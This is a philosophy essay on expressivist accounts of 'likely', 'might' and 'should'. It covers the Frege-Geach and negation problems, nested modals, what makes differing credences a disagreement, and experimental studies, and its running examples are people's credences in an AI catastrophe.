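Ben's credence in catastrophe is 0.08. He can still say "If catastrophe is likely, people should develop AI more slowly", ask "Is catastrophe likely?", or say "Catastrophe is not likely". If the meaning of "catastrophe is likely" is the high credence it expresses, it is hard to see what the words contribute to these sentences, since Ben has no high credence to express.

Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. In the 1960s Geach and John Searle pressed it against theories on which calling something good is simply commending it. Someone who says "If the food is good, we'll stay" has not commended the food. Nor can the expressivist say that the words change their meaning after "if", because they have to mean the same thing in both premises of this argument:

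1. Catastrophe is likely.
2. If catastrophe is likely, we should slow down.
3. So we should slow down.

Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, notes that the difficulty faces any view that explains content by force or by something similar, such as expression.

Most expressivists follow a reply that R. M. Hare gave in 1970. *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* (Schroeder 2008) explains it by comparison with ordinary truth-conditions. "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both. In the same way, a sentence can express a different attitude from one of its parts without that part changing its meaning, provided that a general rule determines the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts. The rule also has to explain why a sentence is inconsistent with its negation and why the argument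 above is good.

Domain semantics has such a rule for "if". Ben accepts the conditional if the nearest state to his own that accepts "Catastrophe is likely" also accepts "We should slow down". He can accept it without having high credence in catastrophe. But an expressivist may also want to treat "should" as expressing an attitude. On Allan Gibbard's model, which Yalcin adapts, the attitude is a kind of plan. A person who thinks that we should slow down has ruled out every complete plan that permits continuing at full speed.

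Schroeder (2011), in *attitudes and epistemics*, identifies a trap in combining two kinds of attitude. Take Ravi, who has not decided whether catastrophe is likely or whether we should slow down, but is sure that if it is, we should. Treat the conditional for simplicity as "Either catastrophe is not likely or we should slow down". If Ravi's mind were just a set of credence functions and a separate set of plans, each function he leaves open could go with each plan he leaves open. One combination would then be a high credence in catastrophe with a plan to carry on, so he could not accept the "or" sentence until he accepted one half of it. Schroeder proves a result of this kind about factual beliefs and accepted norms. The combinations themselves have to be part of Ravi's state:

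| | Slow down | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe likely | Open | Ruled out |
| Catastrophe not likely | Open | Open |

Ravi now leaves both rows and both columns open, but still accepts the conditional. Schroeder argues that the table alone does not specify what state of mind this is. Simon Blackburn described it as being "tied to a tree", like someone who must go one way or the other at a fork. An expressivist could say that Ravi is committed to slowing down if he comes to think catastrophe likely, but would then have to explain this commitment without treating it as a belief about some further fact.

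### Three places for "not"

Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, argued that negation, though it looks simpler than "if", is a fundamental difficulty, because it is easy to confuse accepting the negation of a sentence with merely refusing to accept the sentence. Schroeder sets out the difficulty by putting "not" in each of the three places it can go in a report about Jon. Suppose thinking something wrong is disapproving of it.

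| Report | Attitude |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong | He disapproves of stealing |
| Jon does not think that stealing is wrong | He does not disapprove of stealing |
| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong | He disapproves of not stealing |

"Jon disapproves of stealing" has only two places for "not", so neither negation gives an attitude to match "Jon thinks stealing is not wrong". Perhaps "Stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of something else. To conflict with disapproval of stealing, that something would have to be incompatible with stealing. By the same reasoning, "Not stealing is not wrong" would express disapproval of something incompatible with not stealing. Those two things would be incompatible with each other, so the two sentences would conflict. But the sentences are consistent, since both would be true if stealing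 were morally optional.

The usual response is that "Stealing is not wrong" expresses a further attitude, tolerance, which conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder objects that this assumes the conflict expressivists were supposed to explain. We understand how two beliefs or two intentions conflict, because they are the same attitude towards inconsistent contents. Not every attitude works this way, since a person can consistently wonder whether it will rain and wonder whether it won't. Schroeder instead gives disapproval more structure. If disapproving of stealing is being for blaming people who steal, there is a third place to put "not", and "Stealing is not wrong" expresses being for not blaming them.

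Credence already has this extra structure. To think that catastrophe is likely is to give it a probability above one half, and "not" can apply to "give", to "above one half" or to "catastrophe". The table shows the resulting reports, with a person's state modelled as a set of probability functions, as before.

| Report about Ana | What it requires of her state | Whose state is like that |
|---|---|---|
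| Ana thinks catastrophe is likely | Every function gives it more than 0.5 | Ana |
| Ana does not think catastrophe is likely | Not every function gives it more than 0.5 | Ben, Eve, Ravi, Uma |
| Ana thinks catastrophe is not likely | Every function gives it 0.5 or less | Ben, Eve |
| Ana thinks catastrophe is unlikely | Every function gives it less than 0.5 | Ben |

All three negative reports are false of Ana, who is at 0.60. Eve, at exactly 0.5, believes "not likely" but not "unlikely". Ravi, whose range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and Uma, who has never considered the question, both lack the belief "likely" without having a negative belief.

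This makes "not" much easier to explain for credences than for approval. "Likely" and "not likely" conflict because no number is both above one half and at most one half, so the expressivist doesn't need to add a second attitude and stipulate that it conflicts with the first. Credences also pass the test that disapproval failed. "It is not likely that there will be a catastrophe" and "It is not likely that there will be no catastrophe" are consistent, and Eve accepts both.

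But the advantage depends on the model of the mind. Schroeder criticises Yalcin's 2007 theory for representing each person with a single information state, which implies that anybody who doesn't believe that catastrophe is likely believes that it isn't likely. A person can lack both beliefs, as Uma and Ravi do. Yalcin later allowed a state to leave a proposition unclassified, which deals with cases like Uma's, and sets of functions deal with cases like Ravi's. Yalcin also lets a person's probabilities depend on which question she is considering, so somebody can believe each of two things and irrationally fail to believe both together.

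### Where the attitude belongs

Expressivists who accept all this still disagree about whether the attitude is part of a sentence's meaning. Yalcin thinks the traditional debate went wrong by trying to build the meanings of long sentences out of speech acts or attitudes. He draws a comparison with logic, where "x is tall" is true or false only once we say what x stands for, while the truth of "Somebody is tall" doesn't depend on any such choice. Despite this important difference, "not" and "if" combine with both sentences in the same way, and nobody sees an embedding problem there. On Yalcin's view, "It is likely to rain" differs from "It is raining" in a similar way, because its truth depends on the information state and not on the world.

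So the attitude is not part of a sentence's semantic value, which is what the sentence contributes to longer ones. It comes in only when we explain an utterance. It is fair to ask whether this pragmatic expressivism is expressivism at all. Gibbard introduced expressivism to explain what words mean by the states of mind they express, and Gideon Rosen described its centrepiece as a mapping from statements to mental states. Yalcin's clauses for "likely" don't refer to mental states, and a contextualist can use them too.

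Yalcin answers that expressivism was never best understood as a rival kind of semantics. Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson held that ethical remarks do something different from describing the world, and a theory can keep that claim by giving those remarks a different effect on the conversation. This seems a reasonable use of the name "expressivism". But then a theory's success in handling "if" and "not" doesn't support expressivism over its rivals, so the whole case for it has to come from sentences that aren't embedded in larger ones.

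In *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals*, Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld defend the stronger view that the attitude is the semantic value, or part of it. Their rules specify the states of belief in which a sentence is assertible, deniable or neither, without mentioning truth at a world. "It is raining" is assertible in a state if it is raining in every world the state leaves open, and deniable if it is raining in none of them. "Not" swaps the two conditions. "It might be raining" is assertible whenever "It is raining" is not deniable. The set of states in which a sentence is assertible is the attitude it expresses, so the rules for combining words are rules for combining attitudes.

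Their main evidence concerns "might" and "must" with "or". "Bernie Sanders might or might not win" seems to imply both that he might win and that he might not. But in domain semantics with the usual rule for "or", someone who is certain that he will win accepts the sentence, because she accepts its first half. Such implications are usually explained by assuming that a speaker who knew more would have said more. This explains why "He will win or he won't" suggests that the speaker is unsure, since a speaker who was certain either way would have said so. The explanation fails for "He might win or he might not". If "or" has its usual meaning, every possible speaker could have said something more informative, whether "He might win", "He might not win" or both, so a listener could never explain why the speaker chose the sentence with "or".

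In another example, Meg tosses a fair coin and pockets it before anyone sees how it landed. "Either it landed heads or it must have landed tails" is a sensible remark, though nobody is entitled to assert either half by itself. Domain semantics wrongly requires the speaker to accept one of them. The proposed alternative lets the speaker divide the possibilities she hasn't ruled out into a heads group and a tails group, each of which supports one half. For the Sanders sentence, one group has to leave open that he wins and the other that he loses.

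They show that Yalcin cannot repair his theory by borrowing this rule for "or". In his theory, an empty group of worlds accepts every sentence, so someone who is certain that Sanders will win still accepts that he might or might not. Worse, if having a sibling is having a brother or a sister, anyone who accepts "Jones might have a sibling" would have to accept "Jones has a sibling". Their own theory has the odd consequence that "Jones might be late for work" no longer entails "Jones might be late for work or he might be a murderer". They welcome this, because the longer sentence would imply that he might be a murderer.

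These results count against particular pragmatic theories but do not rule out better ones. The rules also do not make a theory expressivist, since a descriptivist could evaluate sentences at states of belief too, by asking whether each state accepts the fact that the sentence describes. Most of the evidence is about "might" and "must", and the same rule for "or" is too permissive with "likely".

Schroeder has an example showing that we can't avoid the embedding problem by reading "probably" as applying to the whole sentence. Shieva said last night that if her paper wasn't finished by morning, she would ask a toy fortune-telling ball whether to give up, and would follow its advice. Since most of the ball's answers are positive, a friend concludes, "Either she finished or she probably gave up." This differs in meaning from "Probably, she either finished or gave up". Suppose the chance that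 she finished is 50% and only a fifth of the ball's answers are positive. The chance that she finished or gave up is then 50% + 10% = 60%, so the second sentence is acceptable. The friend's sentence is not, because if she didn't finish, she is probably still working.

### "It is probable that he might be hired"

One modal can also appear inside another. Moss imagines a firm discussing candidates, where someone says, "It is probably the case that Bob is a possible hire." People seem to hear this as weaker than "Bob is a possible hire", which suggests that the speaker has settled whether he is one. It is also weaker than "The firm will probably hire Bob", because only believing the latter is a reason to bet on him at even odds. Such nesting occurs outside philosophy too. In 1776 George Washington told his troops that the time was near which "must probably determine" whether Americans would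 be free or slaves.

Domain semantics predicts that "It is probable that" adds nothing here, unless the inner modal is read relative to someone else's information. Moss doubts that paraphrases in terms of a particular body of information will work in general. In the example of Liem's shirt, his friend can be almost certain that her few observations favour green, but she can't say "It is almost certain that Liem is probably wearing green". Only his father, who has far more observations, is in a position to say that.

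A descriptivist might hope for a simpler account. If "Bob might be hired" states a proposition, people can be 70% confident in it, just as they can be 70% confident of rain. Charlow (2019), in *Grading Modal Judgment*, argues that they cannot, at least when "might" concerns their own information. He starts from two sentences that sound contradictory, "It must be raining, but it isn't" and "It may be raining, but maybe it can't be". If they are contradictory, then "must p" entails p, and "might p" entails "it must be that might p". The argument then runs as follows:

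1. On the usual descriptive theory, Ana's evidence leaves open a set of worlds, S, and all her credence falls on S.
2. The two entailments hold in general only if her evidence at every world in S leaves open exactly the worlds in S.
3. If Bob is hired in some world in S, "Bob might be hired" is therefore true at every world in S, and her credence in it is 1.
4. If he is hired in none of them, the sentence is false at every world in S, and her credence in it is 0.

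So a coherent person is either certain that Bob might be hired or certain that this is false. Modelling her with a set of probability functions doesn't help, because each function gives the sentence probability 1 or 0. Dropping the principle that "must p" entails p doesn't help either, because weaker logics designed for belief lead to the same result. A descriptivist can question the other entailment by allowing that people may be unsure what their evidence leaves open. She can also say that "might" concerns someone else's information, such as the hiring committee's. But neither reply explains why "It may be raining, but maybe it can't be" sounds contradictory when the speaker is relying on her own information.

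### Two ways to be unsure whether something is likely

Moss and Charlow both deny that modal sentences state propositions, but they explain graded confidence in them differently. On Moss's account, "probable" depends on a question that the context supplies. A person accepts "It is probable that catastrophe is likely" if her probabilities for certain answers to that question add up to more than half. These are the answers that would each lead her to accept "Catastrophe is likely" if she learned them.

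Dan, for example, accepts that catastrophe is likely if AI arrives early, and he gives early arrival a probability of 0.70. So if the question is when AI will arrive, he accepts "It is probable that catastrophe is likely". But he does not accept "Catastrophe is likely". Domain semantics treats these two sentences as equivalent, so Dan would have to reject both.

Bob's case works similarly if the question is whether the firm will get funding for the post. But if both uses of "might" depend on whether the firm hires Bob, anyone who accepts "It is probable that Bob might be hired" gives some probability to his being hired, and so also accepts "Bob might be hired". To make the longer sentence weaker, as Moss hears it, the uses of "might" have to depend on different questions. This flexibility creates a further problem, because "and" depends on a question too. Moss's system evaluates a conjunction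 by supposing each answer to that question, and "He might come" can hold under every such supposition but fail when nothing is supposed. *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals* shows that "He might come and she might come" therefore need not entail "He might come", even if "might" depends on the same question throughout.

Charlow objects that Dan's 0.70 measures his confidence in a proxy, the proposition that AI will arrive early, rather than his confidence that catastrophe is likely. On Charlow's own theory, people can have credences in the modal claim itself. "Catastrophe is likely" picks out the set of credence functions that give catastrophe a probability above one half, and "It is probable that catastrophe is likely" expresses a credence above one half in that set. Adding another modal requires credences in sets of such sets, and so on.

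Charlow gives an example of someone deciding whether to drink from a lake that may have an algae bloom. She cares about the risk only if a bloom is probable, and she is 60% confident that a bloom is not probable. There need not be any fact about the lake, such as its acidity, whose discovery would settle for her whether a bloom is probable, though Moss's account seems to require one. Charlow's account can also explain why it is irrational to find it probable that Bob might be hired and also probable that he can't be, since it can apply the ordinary rule that credences in a claim and its negation should not add up to more than 1.

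Moss had already objected that a hierarchy of sets of sets is an arcane model of mental life. Charlow replies that it generalises something familiar, since people consider candidates for how to represent the world, such as the opinions of rival experts, as well as candidates for how the world is. A harder question is why credences in probability claims should obey the probability rules. One standard justification is that credences which break the rules are needlessly far from the truth, but on a non-factual view probability claims have no truth to be far from. Charlow relies instead on a version of the Dutch book argument, which shows that people with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Nobody can collect on a bet that a bloom is probable, so his "bets" are actions. Someone who finds it probable that a bloom is probable, and also probable that it isn't, may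 think it worthwhile to drink the lake water and also worthwhile to pay for bottled water to avoid it. Julia Staffel objects that such a person loses only if she settles the question, and she need not. Charlow answers that she is trying to settle it.

Moss's account looks sufficient for many claims about AI, because people who call catastrophe "probably likely" can often name something that would settle the question for them, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI. Charlow's account is more useful for someone who is torn between 10% and 60% and has no idea what evidence would decide between them.

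### Starting from rejection

Credences explain how "not" works with "likely", but Ben's conditional also contains "should". An expressivist about "should" can't use numbers to explain why "We should not slow down" differs from "It is not the case that we should slow down". Some recent work therefore tries to solve the negation problem more generally. *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021) explains "not" using two basic attitudes, assent and dissent, which conflict when a person takes both towards the same thing. It argues that assuming this conflict explains no less than Schroeder's approach, which needs only one attitude but also has to assume that attitude's capacity for conflict.

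*Handling Rejection* likewise takes disagreement as basic in the theory of meaning. "The sun is a star" expresses acceptance of a proposition, and "The sun is not a star" expresses rejection of the same proposition, rather than acceptance of an opposite one. The paper extends this to logic using Greg Restall's idea that an argument is valid when it is incoherent to accept the premises while rejecting the conclusion. That would explain why anyone who accepts "Catastrophe is likely" and "If catastrophe is likely, we should slow down" can't coherently reject "We should slow down", even if none of these sentences describes a fact.

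The paper may seem to assume the answer, but it argues that ordinary semantics also starts from an assumption, that names refer to things, and leaves another theory to explain how. The paper offers such an explanation for disagreement in terms of the commitments people make to one another. Someone who says "It might be raining" commits herself to objecting if anyone asserts something incompatible with rain, and others can criticise her if she doesn't. "Bob may stand up" similarly commits the speaker to objecting to an order that Bob stay seated. By extension, someone who says that we needn't slow down would be committed to objecting to demands that we do.

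Bex-Priestley and Gamester, in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, suggest that expressivists should explain what it is to think that two moral sentences are inconsistent, instead of trying to explain directly why they are. To think them inconsistent is to think that they can't both be true, and expressivists already have accounts of words like "can't". This helps expressivists about epistemic modals less, because they would need an account of that "can't" that doesn't depend on the logic they are still trying to explain. Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, deny that expressivism is the source of the problem.

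Commitments to object fit "might" and "may" better than they fit "likely". If someone says there will be no catastrophe, Ana, Ben and Eve should all object, because all three think one is possible. So an account of the commitments people make when they say "likely" has to include how probable they think catastrophe is, and whether they have to object to each other's probabilities.

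## Disagreement in attitude, applied to credences

Ana's credence in catastrophe is 0.60, and Ben's is 0.08. Expressivists still have to explain why two such credences conflict, and they usually start from C. L. Stevenson's 1930s writings on ethics.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), objects to definitions on which "good" describes what somebody wants. If "good" meant "desired by me", as Stevenson takes Hobbes to hold, people arguing over whether something is good would be saying "I desire this" and "I don't", which can both be true. The same objection counts against the view that "likely" describes the speaker's own evidence. If "good" meant "approved by most people", people arguing over what is good would contradict each other, but they could settle every ethical question by taking a vote.

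In Stevenson's view, people use ethical words mainly to influence attitudes. He gives the example of a munitions maker who declares that war is good. If the man meant only that most people approve of war, he would have to back down on learning that they don't. Instead he might insist more strongly, because he would have more people to win over.

Stevenson therefore distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. In a disagreement in belief, one person believes something and the other disbelieves it. In what he first called a disagreement in interest, one person has a favourable interest in something, the other an unfavourable one, and neither is content to leave the other's interest unchanged. For example, one friend wants them both to go to the cinema tonight, the other prefers the symphony, and each keeps trying to persuade the other.

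Stevenson's later book, *Ethics and Language* (1944), uses the now standard name, disagreement in attitude. Its examples of disagreement in belief include disputes about how light travels and about Leif Ericsson's voyages. In one example of disagreement in attitude, two people are planning to dine together, and one suggests a restaurant with music while the other would rather not hear any. Stevenson also weakens the last condition, so that only one of them needs a motive for changing or questioning the other's attitude.

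Disagreements in attitude often come from disagreements in belief. When two friends disagree about where to spend the evening, one may mention that Greta Garbo is on at the cinema and the other may reply that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven, each hoping to change what the other wants. But facts can't always resolve the disagreement. Two people might know every consequence of a public dole and still disagree about whether it is good, because one is sympathetic and the other is not, or because one is poor and the other rich.

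Stevenson applied the distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in interest to value judgments, chiefly ethical ones. Philosophers such as Price and Yalcin extended expressivism to probability decades later, and the distinction does not fit credences exactly. Ana does not believe outright that there will be a catastrophe, and Ben does not rule one out, so by Stevenson's definition they do not disagree in belief. They do not disagree in interest either, since neither wants a catastrophe. Expressivists can borrow only the general idea that two people's states of mind can conflict even when neither accepts a proposition that the other rejects. They still have to explain what makes credences conflict.

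### Three tests for disagreement

MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) distinguishes several relations that people may mean by "disagreement." One is noncotenability, where nobody could coherently hold both attitudes at once. In another, the attitudes cannot both be satisfied, like the friends' wishes about the evening. In a third, they cannot both be accurate, but applying this relation to credences requires an account of what makes a credence accurate.

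*Chapter 6* (2014), an online symposium on Michael Ridge's book *Impassioned Belief*, discusses a different test. On Ridge's test, two people disagree if they would give incompatible advice in ideal conditions, where both are honest, not hypocritical, and mention everything relevant. The table applies noncotenability, joint satisfaction and Ridge's test to five pairs of people.

| Pair | Could one person hold both states? | Could both states be satisfied? | Could one person follow both people's advice? |
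|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, at 0.60, and Ben, at 0.08 | No | Unclear | No |
| Ana, who loves olives, and Ben, who hates them | No | Yes | Yes |
| One person at 0.60 and another at 0.61 | No | Unclear | Not if the advice is exact |
| Two people with different evidence | No, if their credences differ | Unclear | Not until they share the evidence |
| Ana and Nora, who has no view on how likely catastrophe is | No, though Nora could come to share Ana's | Unclear | Yes |

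Noncotenability gives the expected result for Ana and Ben but the wrong one for olives. Dreier's *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (2009) discusses a similar example of Andy Egan's. Egan, in Canberra, thinks Sydney is nearby, and someone in Boston thinks it is not. Nobody could coherently think both at once, but Egan and the person in Boston have nothing to disagree about.

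One contributor to *Chapter 6* suggests, as a repair, that two people disagree when nobody could coherently think that both are thinking truly. Anyone can coherently think that Egan and the person in Boston are both thinking truly, but nobody can think this of Ana and Ben if calling Ana's judgment true amounts to agreeing that catastrophe is likely. A descriptivist could reply that "likely" works like "nearby", so Ana and Ben may both be thinking truly, each about their own evidence. The repair helps the expressivist only if we have some other reason to think the two words work differently.

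Joint satisfaction works well for olives, since Ana can eat them and Ben can leave them. But Ridge objects that it implies disagreement where there is only a difference, as between a dog that wants a walk and an owner who wants a quiet evening. Joint satisfaction is also hard to apply to credences. An event can satisfy a wish, but no event satisfies a credence of 0.60. If a credence had to match the outcome exactly, no outcome could satisfy Ana's or Ben's.

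Paul Horwich suggests instead that beliefs conflict because people who want the same thing but hold different beliefs about how to get it will favour different actions. Dreier replies with an example in which two people have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller left. One thinks people ought to put up with pain, and the other thinks they ought to take medicine. They disagree, but their actions don't clash, because only one of them wants the dose. If they agreed that people ought to take medicine, they would both try to grab it.

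Bets give a similar result for credences. Ana's credence that AI will arrive early is 0.60, and Ben's is 0.20. If they bet $100 at even odds, Ana on early arrival and Ben on later, Ana expects to gain $20 on average and Ben expects to gain $60. Both are happy to make this bet only because their credences differ.

### Incompatible advice

Ridge's test handles olives better, because Ana would not honestly advise Ben to eat something he hates. It also doesn't require anyone to want to change another person's mind. Ridge thinks this requirement makes Stevenson's definition absurd, since people who will never meet can disagree about the shape of the earth. The test extends easily to credences, especially for those who, like Swanson, already treat assertion as advice. Ana would advise a third person to give catastrophe a credence above one half, and Ben would advise a credence below that.

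Dreier raised a harder case, which involves permission. One person thinks that somebody must do a certain thing, and another thinks that he may leave it undone. The two disagree, but he can follow both people's advice by doing it. A similar difficulty arises with Ravi, whose range runs from 10% to 90%. If Ravi says that the evidence permits any figure in that range, and Ana advises people to settle on 60%, people can follow both by doing so.

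Ridge suggests that permission to do something gives rise to a plan to do it or not, as one pleases, and that nobody can coherently combine this with a firm plan to do it. Similarly, nobody can coherently insist on a credence of 60% and also regard 30% as just as good. This seems right, but as before, Ana and Ravi disagree on this view only about how to respond to the evidence.

A contributor to the symposium also objects that Ridge gets the explanation backwards. People would give conflicting advice because they disagree, so the advice cannot be what makes it a disagreement. The objection applies equally to credences, since Ana's high credence is the reason she would recommend one. Conflicting advice may therefore be a good sign of disagreement without explaining what disagreement is.

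### Small differences, different evidence and no opinion

If one person's credence that AI will arrive early is 0.60 and another's is 0.61, it would be odd to say they disagree, although nobody can have both credences. One reason is that few credences are so exact. Someone who says 60% usually means about 60%, which a person at 0.61 can accept. The two would also act alike in nearly every situation. If they were offered a ticket that paid $1 if AI arrived early, they would choose differently only if the price was between 60 and 61 cents.

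An expressivist can allow that disagreement comes in degrees, or say that people disagree about particular claims. Two people with credences of 0.60 and 0.61 in catastrophe agree that it is likely but disagree about whether its chance is exactly 60%. The difference between credences is not always a good measure of disagreement, though. Credences of 0.01 and 0.001 are closer together than 0.60 and 0.61, but someone with a credence of 0.01 might pay ten times as much as someone with a credence of 0.001 to insure against the same loss.

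Allan Gibbard's riverboat poker story is a good test case for disagreement between people with different evidence. Zack knows that Pete will call only if he can win, and Jack knows that Pete would lose. Suppose that before Pete decides, each thinks there is an even chance he will call. Zack then has a credence of 0.5 that Pete will call and win, and Jack has a credence of 0. Nobody could coherently have both credences, so by noncotenability they disagree. When they share what they know, they both conclude that Pete will fold, and each can see that the other's earlier opinion was reasonable.

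It doesn't follow that they never disagreed. Two travellers, one with an old timetable and one with a misprinted timetable, may reasonably disagree about when the train leaves. But at least one of them must believe something false about the train, whereas Zack's credence of 0.5 is not a false belief about Pete. Ridge's test does not clearly settle the poker case. Given what each knows now, Zack and Jack would give incompatible advice about what to expect. But ideal advisers mention everything relevant, and once Zack and Jack had shared what they know, both would advise people to expect Pete to fold.

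Someone with no opinion can make up her mind without changing it. In an example of Dreier's, someone who has no view on whether the number of stars in our galaxy is odd or even decides that it is odd. Nora would likewise be making up her mind if she adopted Ana's credence, whereas Ben would have to change his, and so would Eve, who has settled on exactly 0.5. So Nora does not disagree with Ana unless she also says that nobody is in a position to give a figure. Uma, who has never considered the question, has no view that could conflict with Ana's.

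### Turning a difference into a disagreement

Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) treats the judgment that someone ought to do something as a plan to do it if one were in that person's position. This avoids a problem with Stevenson's account. Brutus wants Caesar to come to the Senate but can also think that Caesar ought to stay away. Brutus's plan for what to do if he were Caesar matches that judgment better than his wish does.

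Gibbard also has to explain why two people with different plans disagree, while two people with different hair colours do not. He argues that planners need the idea of disagreeing with a plan. Someone who has revised a plan has to treat the old one as rejected, because otherwise it would still be as good an option as the new one. If she thinks other people's judgment is worth consulting, she has a similar reason to treat their plans as rejected when they conflict with hers.

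Ridge is not convinced. The argument may show that it is useful to treat differences in plan as disagreements, but pretending that they are might be just as useful. It also seems to give no reason to treat them as disagreements at an impasse, where neither side thinks the other worth consulting. Gibbard later held that a practice of thinking things through together commits us to counting these hopeless cases as disagreements too. For example, we disagree with a perfectly coherent person who denies that dinosaurs existed, even if no argument could persuade him. Ridge replies that this case is easy because the two beliefs are logically incompatible, and no one has yet shown that two people's plans are.

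Gibbard's point about revision works well for credences. If Ana's credence in catastrophe was 0.40 last year and is different now, she has changed her mind and would reject some of what she said then, whereas if she was hungry last year and isn't now, she has nothing to reject. She would reject 0.40 as her credence now even if it was right for the evidence she had last year.

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, looks for an explanation in conversation. He considers claims about what is funny, delicious or likely together, and suggests that the rules for challenging and defending them create an uncomfortable feeling of controversy, which gives people a reason to align their attitudes. Dreier objects that Ben's attitude will make Ana feel challenged only if she already thinks it disagrees with hers.

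Dreier also imagines a sentence, "It is throbby in here", that people may assert when they have a headache and challenge when they don't. They could follow these rules and still have nothing to disagree about. Yalcin's conversational rule lets Ben reject "Catastrophe is likely" because his credence is low, but a similar rule would let anyone without a headache reject "It is throbby in here". So Yalcin's rule specifies when a person may say "no", but it doesn't explain why saying it expresses disagreement.

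Dreier's own tentative proposal starts from preferences, which have to be coherent. Suppose someone prefers taking the last dumpling to leaving it, and also prefers being polite to being rude. If she realises that taking it would be rude, she has to change one of these preferences. On this view, two people disagree when neither could add the other's attitude to her own without changing her mind. Dreier admits to having no satisfying explanation of why preferences have to be coherent. Another worry is that we may recognise disagreements only because we already know which sentences express real propositions. If so, expressivists cannot use disagreement to explain sentences that, in their view, express none.

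### Whether credences do better than preferences

Like preferences, credences have to be coherent, and the probability calculus gives the exact conditions. However, this requirement doesn't yet distinguish Ana and Ben from two diners, one of whom prefers soup and the other salad. No one person could coherently have both preferences, but the diners don't disagree.

The main difference from plans and tastes is that Ana and Ben are answering the same question about the world. Ridge argues that plans for various circumstances always contain an "I". One binge drinker plans not to drink if he craves a drink on Saturday, and another plans to drink if he craves one. Each plan is about the person who has it, so both can succeed. The same is plausibly true of tastes, since Ana likes how olives taste to her.

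Ana's credence in catastrophe is about an event, not about her, and if Ben came to share it, his credence would be about the same event. Credences about one's own situation behave more like tastes. If Ana thinks it is probably raining where she is, and Ben, in another city, thinks it is probably dry where he is, they don't disagree.

To disagree, two people must also be talking about the same possible world. In one of MacFarlane's examples, Jane says that Mars has two moons, and June, in another possible world, denies it. If June's Mars has three moons, both can be right, and they don't disagree.

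But having the same subject isn't enough either. Ana might fear that AI will arrive early while Ben hopes that it will, and they could still agree about how likely it is. Credences differ from hopes and fears in how they respond to the answer. If Ana and Ben both learned that AI had arrived early, both credences in early arrival would rise to 1, but Ana might still be sorry and Ben pleased. The two people arguing about the dole could know all the facts and still disagree, whereas people who know whether something has happened cannot rationally have different credences that it has. (If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to learn the answer.)

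This is an advantage for the expressivist about probability, but it doesn't fully explain why the credences conflict before anyone knows the answer. Ana can think that 0.08 is the right credence for someone who has read only what Ben has read, but she can't accept it as her own answer to the question they share. That seems enough for disagreement, because the usual counterexamples to treating noncotenability as sufficient, such as olives and Sydney, involve no shared question. A descriptivist will add that one of them must also be wrong about what the evidence supports.

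### What people say about incompatible claims

Khoo and Phillips (2019), in *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*, tested whether people think two such claims can both be true. Their 240 online participants read about two police inspectors investigating a rumour that the gangster Fat Tony has died at the docks. Inspector A finds evidence there suggesting that he did, while Inspector B sees security footage proving that he did not. Each participant read one of six versions. In some, the inspectors made opposite claims, and in others, one called a claim by the Chief of Police true and the other called it false. Participants then rated their agreement that at least one of the inspectors' claims must be false, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The table gives the average ratings.

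| Subject of the claims | Inspectors make opposite claims | Inspectors judge the Chief's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fat Tony died at the docks | 6.03 | 5.89 |
| Fat Tony could have died at the docks | 4.13 | 4.65 |
| "I have served on the police force for twenty years" | 2.64 | 5.67 |

Contextualists can explain why people don't insist that one inspector is wrong when each says what "could" have happened, because each may be describing his own evidence. But contextualists predict a conflict when the inspectors judge a single claim by the Chief, and the average for "could" was near the middle there too. Relativists predict a conflict in both cases. Khoo and Phillips propose instead that "could" sometimes concerns the best available evidence, which may differ between the inspectors' situations. They also propose that "true" means true in the situation of the person using the word.

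In an earlier study, Jonah Katz and Joe Salerno (2017) also found an intermediate result. In the case most like this one, about 50% of participants said two opposed "might" claims could both be true, compared with 24% for plain factual claims and 97% for claims with "I".

Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell, in *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, reanalysed Khoo and Phillips's data and found that people were divided between agreeing and disagreeing about the "could" claims, a split that an average near the middle can hide. They then ran their own experiment, with 540 participants in the final sample. In one scenario, Jed sees a man approaching and says that the man might be Fred. Two minutes later, a security guard with a better view says to herself that the man can't be Fred, because Fred has a scar. Participants said whether Jed's remark was true before and after the guard's information came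 in, and whether his remark and the guard's could both be true.

After reading three imaginary participants' answers and their criticisms of one another, they chose which one's work to approve. The choices suggested three groups:

- 316 people (58%) fitted relativism, on which Jed's remark was true at first but no longer is.
- 128 (24%) fitted contextualism, on which it was true and still is.
- 96 (18%) fitted what the study calls objectivism, on which it was never true, though Jed was justified in making it.

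People in the contextualist group were nearly 50 percentage points more likely than people in either of the other two groups to say that a "might" claim and its later correction could both be true. So ordinary speakers may not share a single view about when such claims conflict. Beddor and Egan, in *Might do better*, defend a flexible relativism on which judgments about "might" depend on the question the conversation is addressing.

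These results are only indirect evidence about Ana and Ben, because the questions were about the truth of claims with "might" and "could", not "likely". An expressivist thinks that Ana and Ben can disagree without either saying anything false, so a participant who denies that one of the claims must be false may still think that the speakers disagree. Expressivists can also explain why people hesitate over the question, but so can contextualists and relativists.

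In a second session a week later, Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell asked about speakers who did not take back a "might" claim after learning that the possibility was false. On average, participants had no strong preference about whether the speakers should have done so. This makes it less likely that differences over "might" become disagreements because of a general pressure to bring attitudes into line, of the kind MacFarlane describes.

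## What the AI pessimist and the AI optimist disagree about

Ana, the AI pessimist, and Ben, the AI optimist, are answering the same question and leave open the same four possibilities, in which AI arrives either before 2030 or later, with or without a catastrophe. They spread their probability differently over these possibilities, so Ana gives catastrophe a probability of 0.60 and Ben gives it 0.08.

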